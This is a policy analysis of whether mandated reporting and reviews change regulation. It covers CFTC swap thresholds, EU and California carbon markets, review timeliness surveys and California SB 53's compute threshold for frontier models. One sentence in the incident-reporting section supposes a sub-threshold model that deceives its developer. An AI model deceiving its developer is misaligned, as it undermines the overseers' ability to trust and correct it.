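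The regulators had little data on which to base the $3 billion threshold. According to the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018), they took 0.001% of the estimated size of the US market, a ratio that several commenters had suggested. This implies a market of about $300 trillion. Because they expected much better data soon, they set a temporary threshold of $8 billion and ordered the CFTC's staff to study the question. Unless the agency acted, the threshold would fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017.

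Companies began reporting their swaps to central databases, called swap data repositories, at the end of 2012. CFTC staff published a preliminary report in 2015 and a final one in August 2016 on the de minimis threshold, the amount of swap dealing above which a firm must register as a dealer. Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC staff publishes final report on de minimis threshold for swap dealer* (2016) gives the staff's estimate that a $3 billion threshold could bring in up to 84 more dealers, when about 105 had registered. The staff did not recommend a threshold.

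Bad data were one reason the CFTC delayed lowering the threshold above which firms must register as swap dealers. The law firm Cadwalader noted in *CFTC Staff Issues Final Swap Dealer De Minimis Exception Report* (2016) that the staff kept finding errors in the reports and trusted the notional amounts only for interest rate swaps and credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Two months later, the CFTC's *Order Establishing De Minimis Threshold Phase-In Termination Date* (2016) called the data "not sufficient" to assess specific changes and postponed the lower threshold by a year. The agency also wanted to finish its rule on how much capital dealers must hold, because nobody could estimate the cost of registering without it. In 2017 it postponed the change by another year.

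The reporting form also lacked the one item that the study needed most. The exemption depends on how much dealing a firm does, but the form did not ask whether a firm entered a swap as a dealer or, say, to protect itself against rising interest rates. For the 2018 decision, the staff worked around this in four steps:

1. They combined a year of trades from all four repositories and removed trades between affiliates and trades with no US party. This left about 4.4 million trades among 39,107 parties, with a notional amount of $221.1 trillion excluding commodity swaps.
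2. They set aside kinds of firm that rarely deal, such as investment funds, insurers and most commercial companies.
3. They treated any remaining firm as a likely dealer if it had traded with at least ten parties and its total exceeded the threshold they were testing.
4. They counted a trade as covered if at least one side was a likely dealer, and a party as covered if it had traded with at least one likely dealer.

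| Threshold | Notional amount covered | Trades covered | Parties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 99.96% | 99.83% | 90.75% |
| $8 billion | 99.95% | 99.77% | 88.80% |
| $100 billion | 99.88% | 99.20% | 81.19% |

Lowering the threshold to $3 billion would have brought in another $19 billion of notional amount, 2,404 trades and 680 parties. The CFTC judged this too small a gain to justify the cost, and it worried that some small dealers would leave the market to avoid registering. In November 2018 it made the $8 billion threshold permanent.

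The figures depend heavily on how the staff defined coverage. A trade counts as covered if either side is a dealer, and large banks are on one side of nearly every trade. Coverage will therefore be close to 100% at almost any threshold that the large banks exceed, as in the row for $100 billion. On trades and notional amount alone, the CFTC could have justified a threshold more than ten times higher.

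The CFTC declined to raise the threshold above $8 billion because fewer customers would then deal with a regulated firm. At $20 billion, the share of parties covered would have fallen by 2.80 percentage points, which the agency considered a good reason not to go higher. At $3 billion, the share would have risen by 1.96 points, which it described as a very limited benefit. These judgments are compatible if one also values stability, as the CFTC did, but the data alone did not show that $8 billion was the right threshold.

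The advocacy group Better Markets objected that percentages hid the 680 parties who would gain protection. It also criticized the ten-party filter, arguing that a firm that stands ready to trade with nine customers can still be a dealer. The CFTC replied that 83% of registered dealers had at least ten counterparties, but that means the filter would have missed about one in six of them. The staff's totals, however, included swaps unrelated to dealing, which overstated some firms' dealing.

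The evidence was weakest for commodity swaps, which farmers and energy companies use to protect themselves against price changes. The staff could not calculate reliable notional amounts because the contracts used different units, grades and delivery locations. Registered dealers took part in 86% of these trades, compared with more than 99% in the other categories. Six senators asked how the agency could justify an $8 billion threshold for energy swaps without the relevant data. The agency answered that a lower threshold might drive out the small dealers on whom many of these customers rely. That is plausible, but the argument rested on economic reasoning and industry comments, and the agency could have made it in 2012.

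Politics could also explain the outcome. In December 2015, a statement accompanying a federal spending act directed the CFTC to set the threshold at $8 billion or more within 60 days. The agency missed the deadline. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on the Swap Dealer De Minimis*, Giancarlo (2016) urged it to follow "Congress's clear instruction". He became the agency's head in 2017 and had settled on $8 billion before the staff analyzed the better data.

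Still, the study seems to have helped win over people who might have disagreed. Dan Berkovitz, who held a Democratic seat on the commission, voted for the $8 billion threshold. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* (2018), he relied on the finding that about 98% of swap trades already involved a registered dealer. He also called the decision one of the first in which the agency used repository data to set policy, nearly six years after companies started reporting.

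So the data probably did not change the number, though they made it easier to defend and may have prevented a higher one. They also gave officials a reason to reject the stricter default. A stricter default gives companies less to gain from delay, but it is less effective if the agency can postpone it, as the CFTC did twice. Meanwhile, as Giancarlo complained, firms had to prepare for a change that might never happen.

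The SEC's parallel review of swaps based on single companies' shares or debts has gone more slowly. Companies began reporting these trades in November 2021, and the staff's study was due three years later. The study had still not appeared when the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) kept the higher temporary thresholds in place until May 2028, sixteen years after regulators adopted them.

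In 2012 the SEC estimated that swaps other than credit default swaps made up about 5% of activity. The study published in spring 2026 put their share in 2024 at over 99% (SEC, 2026). Most of that activity came from repeated amendments to existing contracts. Their share was about 95% when counting only new trades and early terminations, and 66% when counting contracts still open at the end of the year. The 2012 estimate was far too low on any of these measures, although the 2011 data behind it were so limited that some of the difference may reflect better reporting.

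Registered dealers took part in about 98% of this larger market by notional amount. The trade associations SIFMA and ISDA, in *Staff Report on the Definitions of Security-Based Swap Dealer* (2026), have already cited the similar figure for credit default swaps as evidence that the current threshold is right. But the SEC's staff also identified 60 unregistered firms that may have exceeded even the higher temporary threshold for other swaps, compared with only 53 registered firms in total. The staff could not say whether the 60 had broken the rule, because the SEC's data also did not identify dealing activity. The CFTC had documented that gap five years before the SEC's reports began.

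SB 53's reports would not support a study like either of these. Swap data covered firms on both sides of the threshold, so officials could test how many firms a lower threshold would add. Only companies already above a threshold report under SB 53, so the Department of Technology will learn nothing from their filings about developers just below it. To learn about those developers, the department would need either a short registration form that collects their compute and revenue figures or estimates from outside researchers. It should also decide what it wants to calculate before anyone designs the form.

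### Emissions trading in Europe and California

In an emissions trading system, the government limits total emissions and issues allowances that each permit one ton. A company that needs more allowances buys them from one with extra. Allowances are valuable only if they are scarce, so a government that overestimates emissions can issue so many that the limit does little to reduce emissions.

The European Union started trading emissions allowances in January 2005, before it had verified emissions figures for the installations it covered. National governments had decided how many allowances to issue, largely from data and forecasts that companies supplied in a hurry. Companies received most of their allowances free, and a higher estimate of their emissions could get them more. As with the ratchet effect, a company gained by making its starting position look worse than it was.

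The first verified figures appeared in spring 2006. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports that the price of an allowance fell from €30 on April 24 to €11.50 on May 2, after several countries announced lower emissions than traders had expected. Ellerman and Buchner, in *Over-Allocation or Abatement*, calculated that emissions in 2005 were about 4% below the allowances issued, a surplus of more than 80 million tons given roughly 2.1 billion allowances a year. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found a gap of about 3% for the first two years combined. Companies generally could not save these allowances for the next trading period, which began in 2008, and by the end of 2007 an allowance cost only a few cents.

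A surplus does not prove that governments issued too many allowances. Suppose they issued 100 and companies emitted 96. If companies would have emitted 102 without a price on carbon, the limit constrained them and they cut more than they had to. If they would have emitted 97, the limit was too loose from the start. Ellerman and Buchner pose the question of which happened in their title. The verified figures show only the 96, so answering it requires an estimate of what companies would have emitted without the carbon price.

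California collected emissions data before it capped emissions. A 2006 law required the state's Air Resources Board to make emissions reporting mandatory. Companies filed the first reports in 2009, and independent verification became mandatory the following year. When the cap began in 2013, the board had several years of figures from the facilities the cap covered. It set the first year's limit at 162.8 million tons, about 2% below its forecast of those facilities' 2012 emissions. In the first auction, in November 2012, allowances sold for $10.09, just above the state's minimum price of $10, and prices did not crash as they had in Europe.

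California had better data than Europe, but it also had a proportionally larger surplus than Europe had in 2005. The companies it covered emitted only about 145 million tons in 2013, some 11% below the limit. Other parts of the program's design held up the price of allowances. The state would not sell them below a minimum price, and companies could save them for later years, when the limit would be tighter. California's officials had also watched the European system struggle and could avoid its mistakes without new figures of their own.

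Past emissions cannot fully predict future ones, because economic growth, fuel prices and the weather all change how much a company emits. The first emissions limit depended on a forecast. Forecasting is harder for a lawmaker who sets a threshold for AI models, since the compute used for leading models can change much faster than a state's emissions.

Europe's second trading period is better evidence that reports can change a rule. In 2006, governments proposed emissions limits for 2008 to 2012, subject to the European Commission's approval. Peter Zapfel, a Commission official, said after the price crash that the first year's results provided "a much better fact-based platform". The Commission started from verified 2005 emissions, adjusted them for expected growth and efficiency, and cut the governments' proposed totals by about 10%. It is hard to find reported data changing specific numbers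 between the proposal and the final decision in the other cases.

The EU also made the cuts because it had to meet its Kyoto Protocol emissions target in those years and because the crash had embarrassed the Commission. Officials would probably have wanted tighter limits even without the data, but the verified figures let them show each government how much too generous its proposal was.

Although the Commission had the better figures, Poland and Estonia sued over its use of them, and in 2009 an EU court annulled its decisions on their plans because it had exceeded its powers by replacing their figures with its own. The recession that began in 2008 reduced emissions and pushed prices down again. The verified data had corrected the starting point, but they could not be used to predict the recession.

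### Collections that ended too soon

After issuing its 2016 methane standards for new and modified oil and gas sites, the EPA planned to regulate the much larger number of existing sites. It wanted to know what equipment those sites had, how much it leaked and which controls companies already used, so on November 10, 2016, the agency sent out a mandatory information request in two parts. About 15,000 owners and operators had to list their wells and equipment in a short survey. A sample of facilities had about six months to complete a longer, detailed survey on their emissions and controls.

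Donald Trump had won the presidential election two days earlier. On March 1, 2017, officials from eleven states asked the new EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, to drop the request. He withdrew it the next day, saying he wanted to assess whether the agency needed the information. The longer survey was not yet due, so the EPA did not get most of the facts about costs and controls that it had wanted for a rule.

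When the EPA withdrew its survey request, it gave up both the data and the plan to use them. The missing data do not explain the lack of a rule, because an administration that did not want to limit methane from existing sites would not have done so even with a complete survey. The EPA issued requirements for existing sites in December 2023, under President Biden, without repeating the full request. By then it had years of greenhouse gas reports and many outside studies to draw on. It could regulate without the survey, though the survey might have made the rule cheaper or more precise.

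Federal reporting on AI ended in much the same way. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, to make AI companies report to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted, and models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

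The department began collecting information in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report each quarter whether they had trained or planned to train a model above the threshold. Those that answered yes would have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The department expected the rule to affect no more than fifteen companies. Public comments closed in October, and the department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

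The proposed rule would have filled one of the gaps in SB 53 by requiring companies to report planned training runs up to six months ahead, so officials would have known about some models before they existed. SB 53's transparency reports and internal-use summaries come only once a model is released or already in use inside the company.

The Commerce Department said it needed the federal reports to judge whether the military could rely on advanced models, whether American industry needed support, and how well companies guarded their models against foreign theft. Its stated aims did not include setting a safety standard for all developers, although people who wanted one could have hoped to use the results. The department kept companies' answers confidential and published no analysis of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers influenced any decision.

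Both collections started too late in a presidency. The EPA sent its request ten weeks before a new president took office, and the Commerce Department proposed its rule about four months before. In each case an official or president could end the reporting without Congress. California's governor cannot end SB 53's reports alone, but officials still choose what to do with them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, just as the first reports come due, so the people who read them will mostly answer to a governor who did not sign the law.

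## Surveys of mandatory reviews and reports to legislatures

The Toxics Release Inventory, the swap data and the European carbon market are well documented partly because something notable happened to them, so they may not be typical. Researchers, auditors and journalists have also surveyed large groups of mandatory reviews and reports, most of them obscure. They find that officials often deliver required reviews late or not at all, and that lawmakers act on only a minority of the findings they receive.

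### Programs designed to learn from evidence

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programs that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also worked to gather new evidence for that review. They call this combination planned adaptation.

The survey started with a 1996 summary of what nearly 40 agencies had done when President George H. W. Bush told them in 1992 to re-examine their rules. That summary yielded only eleven candidates. Lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. Most of the agency programs concerned health, safety or the environment.

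McCray and colleagues then dropped more than half of the initiatives, either because they had changed only minor requirements or because the team could not confirm that they had taken place. Six of those dropped were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. The team also excluded agencies that had either changed rules or studied their effects, but not both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies on how well its safety rules worked, but its staff did not know of any rule it had adjusted as a result.

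Five of the 32 initiatives qualified:

- the EPA's health standards for six common air pollutants
- aircraft safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes
- the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of drugs after approval
- nutrition standards for people
- nutrition standards for animals

The strongest example is the air pollution program, in which Congress ordered the EPA to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarize the research, outside specialists check the summary, and separate policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. Congress also funded ten years of research on particulate matter (particles in the air) to inform the coming reviews. As studies showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, the EPA changed its standard from all suspended particles to those under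 10 micrometers, and later to those under 2.5. But the agency repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

The drug program is a weaker example because doctors had little incentive to report suspected side effects, and much of what McCray and colleagues admired was still only proposed.

In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. Outsiders such as Congress imposed this arrangement, and no agency promoted it enthusiastically. Some officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. An agency that changes its mind can look weak, and companies may resent having to comply with a rule the agency might soon drop.

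As written, SB 53's yearly review of definitions has both features. But the air pollution reviews, unlike this one, go to an agency that can change the standard itself. The safety board's recommendations also go to authorities that can act on them, and those authorities had adopted over 80% of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations.

Five of 32 is about 16%, but this is not the success rate of a typical program, because the candidates came from agencies' own accounts and people's suggestions, which favor initiatives that someone thought worth mentioning. McCray and colleagues also say further research might turn up more cases. The features the five share are only suggestive, because the paper does not compare how common they were in those five and in the 27 initiatives that failed to qualify.

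### How often reviews and reports arrive on time

British law generally requires a government department to review a new regulation within five years or explain why a review would be inappropriate. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, checks the quality of these reviews. Its *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) reports that departments completed 72% of reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40% in the next two years, partly because of the pandemic. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reports that the environment department had missed the deadline for all 49 reviews that had come due; another seven were not due yet.

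Australian officials complete close to 100% of their required reviews, according to *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023). The prime minister presses ministers whose reviews are overdue, and an oversight office publishes a list of the overdue reviews. In Britain, a minister who ignores the duty to review faces no legal penalty. The comparison makes Australia look somewhat better than it should, because Australia requires reviews mainly of rules that have a large economic effect or that the government adopted without a proper analysis.

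Britain tried something similar in 2025, when the Regulatory Policy Committee, chaired by Stephen Gibson, began publicizing each department's overdue reviews and wrote to the officials in charge. The committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the backlog fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December, then stayed at 47 until May 2026 as new reviews became overdue. Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026) reports that it was 40 by November. The publicity probably helped, but departments can shrink the backlog by finishing reviews years late, so a smaller backlog does not mean that they have become punctual.

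Most European Union laws include review clauses. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined four departments of the European Commission and found review clauses in 32 of 34 recent laws. But the Commission had missed the deadline for 69 of 85 reviews, by just over a year on average, and rarely told legislators why. Some of the delay came from member governments that had been slow to apply the law or send in data. The Commission may also have a motive for delay. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, in *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, point out that an evaluation can lead to changes, or even a repeal, that the Commission does not want.

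California's record looks even worse, though the data are poor. State agencies must file their reports to the Legislature with the Office of Legislative Counsel, which keeps a public register. CalMatters (2024), a news organization that covers state government, found that agencies had filed 138 of the 867 reports due between January 1 and December 9, 2024, 68 of those late. An earlier count by CalMatters (2024) found that more than 70% of the 1,118 reports due over about a year were missing.

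| Reviews or reports | Delivered on time |
|---|---|
| UK reviews, 2016–2018 | 72% |
| UK reviews, the following two years | Under 40% |
| UK environment department's reviews | None of the 49 due |
| European Commission reviews, 2013–2016 | 16 of 85 (19%) |
| California agency reports, January to early December 2024 | 70 of 867 on the register (8%) |

The true figure for California is higher than 8%, perhaps much higher. Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but not filed them properly, and nobody knows how many did this. Some reports may also have reached legislators through a committee without being entered in the register.

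The same register now includes the Department of Technology's advice on AI definitions. The entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the advice as a yearly requirement with no end date. Anyone who checks could therefore see that a report was missing, but some lawmakers and staff told CalMatters that they seldom use the register. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 733* (2025), as introduced, would require each agency to send legislators a yearly list of the reports it has not yet submitted, similar to the lists that Australia and Britain publish.

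### Whether anyone planned to collect the data

A review done on time can still be useless if nobody collected the right data beforehand. EU auditors found that 73 of 102 laws required member governments to monitor how the law was working. In about two thirds of 80 completed reviews, the reviewers acknowledged problems with their data, such as missing figures or too few responses to a consultation. In Britain, departments are supposed to plan how they will evaluate a regulation when they propose it. Gibson and Kenche report that the Regulatory Policy Committee rated more than one in five of these plans weak or very weak.

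Evaluation planning is a smaller problem than lateness in these figures, but they probably understate it, because a monitoring clause can require governments to collect data that turn out not to answer the review's question. This happened with US swap reports, which did not identify dealing. SB 53's reports will similarly leave out developers just below its compute threshold.

### What happens to a finished review

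Legislators often act before a review arrives. In 2016 California temporarily exempted some agricultural vehicles from inspection and ordered the Highway Patrol to report on the effects by January 1, 2022. This is a simple form of experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try a rule for a limited time and use the results to decide whether to keep it. The Highway Patrol finished the report in October 2021 but did not release it to legislators until August 2022, one day after they voted to renew the exemption. Tom Lackey, who wrote both bills, told CalMatters that the report could have changed the second one.

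The exemption had a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The clause put pressure on legislators to pass a renewal, but the Highway Patrol could deliver its report late without consequences, even though such clauses should encourage timely reviews. Gibson and Kenche add that lawmakers may renew a popular rule without any review. A sunset clause can also create more work than officials can handle. In 2022 the British government proposed to let more than 2,400 laws inherited from the EU expire by the end of 2023 unless ministers decided to keep them. The number turned out to be closer to 4,000, and after objections in Parliament the government narrowed the plan to a list of 600.

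Governments also ignore their own timetables. In February 2021 the British government decided to double the charge for plastic shopping bags from 5p to 10p and extend it to small shops. The official review of the 5p charge, which was meant to inform that decision, came out three months later.

Gibson and Kenche quote the Regulatory Policy Committee as saying that even properly completed reviews "very rarely" lead to changes in the regulation. More recently, the committee's *From review to reform* (2026) reports many instances in which a review made a well-supported case for amending a rule and nobody followed it up, but it gives no count. Some reviews find that a rule works well and should stay as it is, so a low rate of amendment is not always a failure.

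*Towards a regulatory cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) examined 225 European Commission impact assessments (studies of a proposal's likely effects) for updates to existing laws between 2003 and 2014. Only 33, about 15%, used an earlier evaluation. The Commission used an evaluation only if it was ready before work on the impact assessment began.

The Commission has since improved. In 2013 it committed to evaluating existing laws before proposing changes. The EU auditors found that 23 of 29 impact assessments from 2014 to 2016 referred to an earlier review, and by 2022 the Commission followed its "evaluate first" principle in almost 90% of relevant cases. But both standards are fairly easy to meet. The Commission may evaluate the old law while it is already preparing the new one, so the results can easily come too late to affect the proposal, and a reference to a review does not show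 that the review changed anything.

In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that laboratory tests of vehicle emissions might not reflect real driving, so cars on the road could pollute more than the legal limit. Two months later the Commission published an impact assessment on vehicle emissions that did not take this into account, although the review was public, directly relevant and available in time. The "Dieselgate" scandal over emissions cheating broke in September 2015.

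Elected lawmakers seldom respond quickly either. Of 77 Commission reports, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 and the Council to 27 within six months of receiving them. The auditors looked for reactions in committee agendas and minutes, so they would have missed a legislator who read a report and used it a year later.

In California, the closest evidence concerns the state auditor, who investigates programs at lawmakers' request and often recommends changes to the law. According to CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings*, legislators failed to enact about three in four of the recommendations addressed to them, leaving more than 300 outstanding. More than 60 bills based on audit findings died, and Governor Newsom vetoed at least a dozen others. State agencies carried out roughly three quarters or more of the recommendations they received. Unlike legislators, agencies must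 explain publicly why they have not acted. Passing a statute is also much harder than changing an office procedure.

SB 53's reports follow the harder of these two routes. But the audit figure is an imperfect measure of influence, because some of the rejected recommendations may have been bad ideas, and legislators might have passed some of the successful ones without an audit.

Legislators sometimes order a report to put off a difficult issue, CalMatters notes. But a spokesperson for Newsom said that the administration can prioritize a report if legislative staff say they urgently need it for a decision. A committee that plans to amend SB 53 in 2027 could ask the next governor's administration to do the same.

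### What to expect from a typical mandated report

These surveys record whether officials completed a review, whether someone cited it and whether the rule changed, but not whether the revised rule worked better than the old one would have.

The selection of cases could bias the counts in either direction. Many of the reviews concern minor regulations that nobody had much reason to revisit, so the results may be too pessimistic for a prominent AI law. They may also be too optimistic, because Gibson and Kenche chose their five jurisdictions partly because the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, ranks their review systems highly. Only about one in four OECD members systematically requires such reviews, and governments that care less about reviews probably have worse records.

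A rough estimate of the chance that a single report changes a law combines two probabilities. The first is the chance that the report arrives while it can still affect a bill, which might be 50% to 80%. This is higher than most of the on-time rates because a report that is a few weeks late can still be useful and California's register misses some finished ones. The second is the chance that lawmakers then change the law because of the report, perhaps 10% to 25%. The top of that range comes from the California audits, and the bottom allows for Britain's experience and for changes that would have happened anyway. Multiplying the two gives 5% to 20%, or roughly one report in ten, before considering any evidence specific to AI.

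If each yearly report had an independent 10% chance of leading to a change in the law, the chance that at least one of five would do so is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). But a legislature that ignored the first four reports is likely to ignore the fifth, so about 25% is probably more realistic over five years. The chance of a better law is lower, since some changes will be mistakes.

This estimate fits the Department of Technology's report best. SB 53's other two annual reports need not recommend anything, so their odds should start lower. Strong backing from a governor or a legislative leader could raise the odds for all three. Gibson and Kenche conclude that every remedy they considered depends on such support. The case of Australia's prime minister shows that it can greatly raise completion rates, though it does not necessarily affect what happens afterward.

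## The evidence for changing California's definition of a frontier model

The Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027, and new evidence appeared on December 4, 2026. Anthropic disclosed that day that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model therefore probably leaves out some of the most capable models available. Anthropic volunteered this information, which none of the reports that SB 53 requires would have revealed.

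### What the department reviews

The review clause is section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must assess recent evidence each year and recommend whether and how to update three definitions. Each definition has a stated aim:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
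- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers with ample resources.

The department has to take five matters into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the law will apply
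- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

If a federal law or regulation also defines frontier models, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A definition from Congress could therefore largely settle the recommendation. Congress has not passed one, but Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

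The five matters do not include how well a definition tracks danger. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had asked the governor's working group to add this consideration, along with how hard a definition is to evade and how easily it adapts. The group's draft already listed early determination, measurability and outside verification, and the statute has close versions of all three. The stated aims fill part of the gap, since a definition that misses the frontier fails the first aim however simple it is. But if the department considered only the five matters, it could recommend a definition that is easy to administer but covers the wrong models.

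Arnold and Bernardo also called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and noted that the final draft of SB 1047 allowed almost no updating. SB 53 has a yearly review, but it can only result in advice to the Legislature.

For the 2026 review, the California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a field for each definition. It said it would review only comments that arrived before June 1, and it planned information sessions on how to submit them. On the form, the department told people to leave out confidential and proprietary information because it might publish every response with the sender's name. In August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing for the review. By early December, the department had apparently published neither the comments nor its recommendations.

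The comment period closed six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still use the disclosure, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence and does not limit that evidence to what people submit.

### What the required reports leave out

Training compute is the main quantity SB 53 uses to decide who is covered, but none of the reports the law requires has to state how much compute a developer used to train a model. The thresholds that a framework must describe are for dangerous capabilities, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows. The seven basic facts in a transparency report include the release date and supported languages but not compute, and the incident form doesn't ask for it either. A developer could choose to mention compute in an internal-use summary.

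A published transparency report does not show that a model crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, because leading developers already publish system cards with their models, including models that may fall below it. A missing report could mean that the model is too small, or that the developer miscounted or ignored the law. The attorney general could not tell which from the filings.

In the European Union, by contrast, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the EU's compute threshold, so officials at least have a list of those models.

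Incident reports have the same gap. SB 53 defines every kind of critical safety incident as involving a frontier model, so it does not require a report if a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations deceives its developer. Officials will therefore receive no evidence on whether models just below the threshold cause trouble, which they would most need to know before moving it.

The Legislature could fill these gaps cheaply by requiring anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to file a short, confidential registration form. Developers would report the range their model falls in, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, or above 10^26. A range would reveal less to competitors than an exact figure if the form leaked, and it is enough to count how many models each possible threshold would cover.

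### Forecasts, efficiency and later training

When SB 53 passed, people expected its threshold of 10^26 operations to cover too many models before long. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At that rate the number nearly doubles every year, and many of the 200 would be well behind the best models of their time.

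Gains in algorithmic efficiency create the opposite problem. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A developer could then match today's frontier while staying far below the threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo warned that a threshold could cover large models with manageable risks while also missing small ones with serious risks, an outcome they called unfortunate but entirely plausible.

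Measured efficiency gains don't apply equally to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A gain that a leading company measures on its own models may therefore overstate what a small startup could achieve. This is a reason to be cautious about setting the threshold far below 10^25, though it matters less for a cut from 10^26 to 10^25.

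Training also has more stages than it used to. Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change around April 2024. The speedup roughly coincides with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

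Figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) suggest how much the later stage of training can add to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149.

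These comparisons show why counting only pretraining compute would be a mistake, but they concern loss rather than compute, so they do not show that compute is a poor guide. SB 53 also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a developer would not escape the law by shifting its effort there from pretraining. The department should keep this broader count whatever threshold it recommends.

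### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic released its figures in response to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses over time and proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on that measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and wrote that labs "rarely share this kind of data". Radar Digital reports that the same post contained the statement about compute.

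Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in Chinese. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it endorsed SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish conceded that publishing the information would help competitors but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

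He also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company that asks for a rule covering more of its own models is more credible than one asking for a rule on its rivals. But the statement also made Anthropic look efficient a few weeks after its shares began trading, so the company could also benefit from it.

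#### How Anthropic's count compares with the statute's

Anthropic and California may count training compute differently. SB 53 includes compute for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, interprets this as a cumulative total. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another report in Chinese, describes Anthropic's figure as the compute for a single training run.

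If that description is right, a model could exceed 10^26 operations by California's count but not by Anthropic's. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it. The company later continues pretraining it with another 3 × 10^25 operations, then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Each run is well under the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model under SB 53.

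Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the difference between the counts. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that Anthropic clarified on social media that its figure includes later training. It is unclear how the counts treat earlier versions of a model. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute as an outsider, replied to the post that Anthropic and OpenAI both probably continue pretraining existing models.

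A developer might use a very large model to generate examples and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. SB 53 also does not expressly state whether the operations that produced the examples count toward the smaller model's total. Counting them could push the smaller model over the threshold.

Even so, the difference in counting is unlikely to account for the whole disclosure. Kaplan's post, as quoted by backslashN, also says that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. If a model's latest run took 3 × 10^25, its earlier training would have to add another 7 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. Some Claude models may cross the threshold on the state's count, but probably not all of them.

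#### What follows under SB 53

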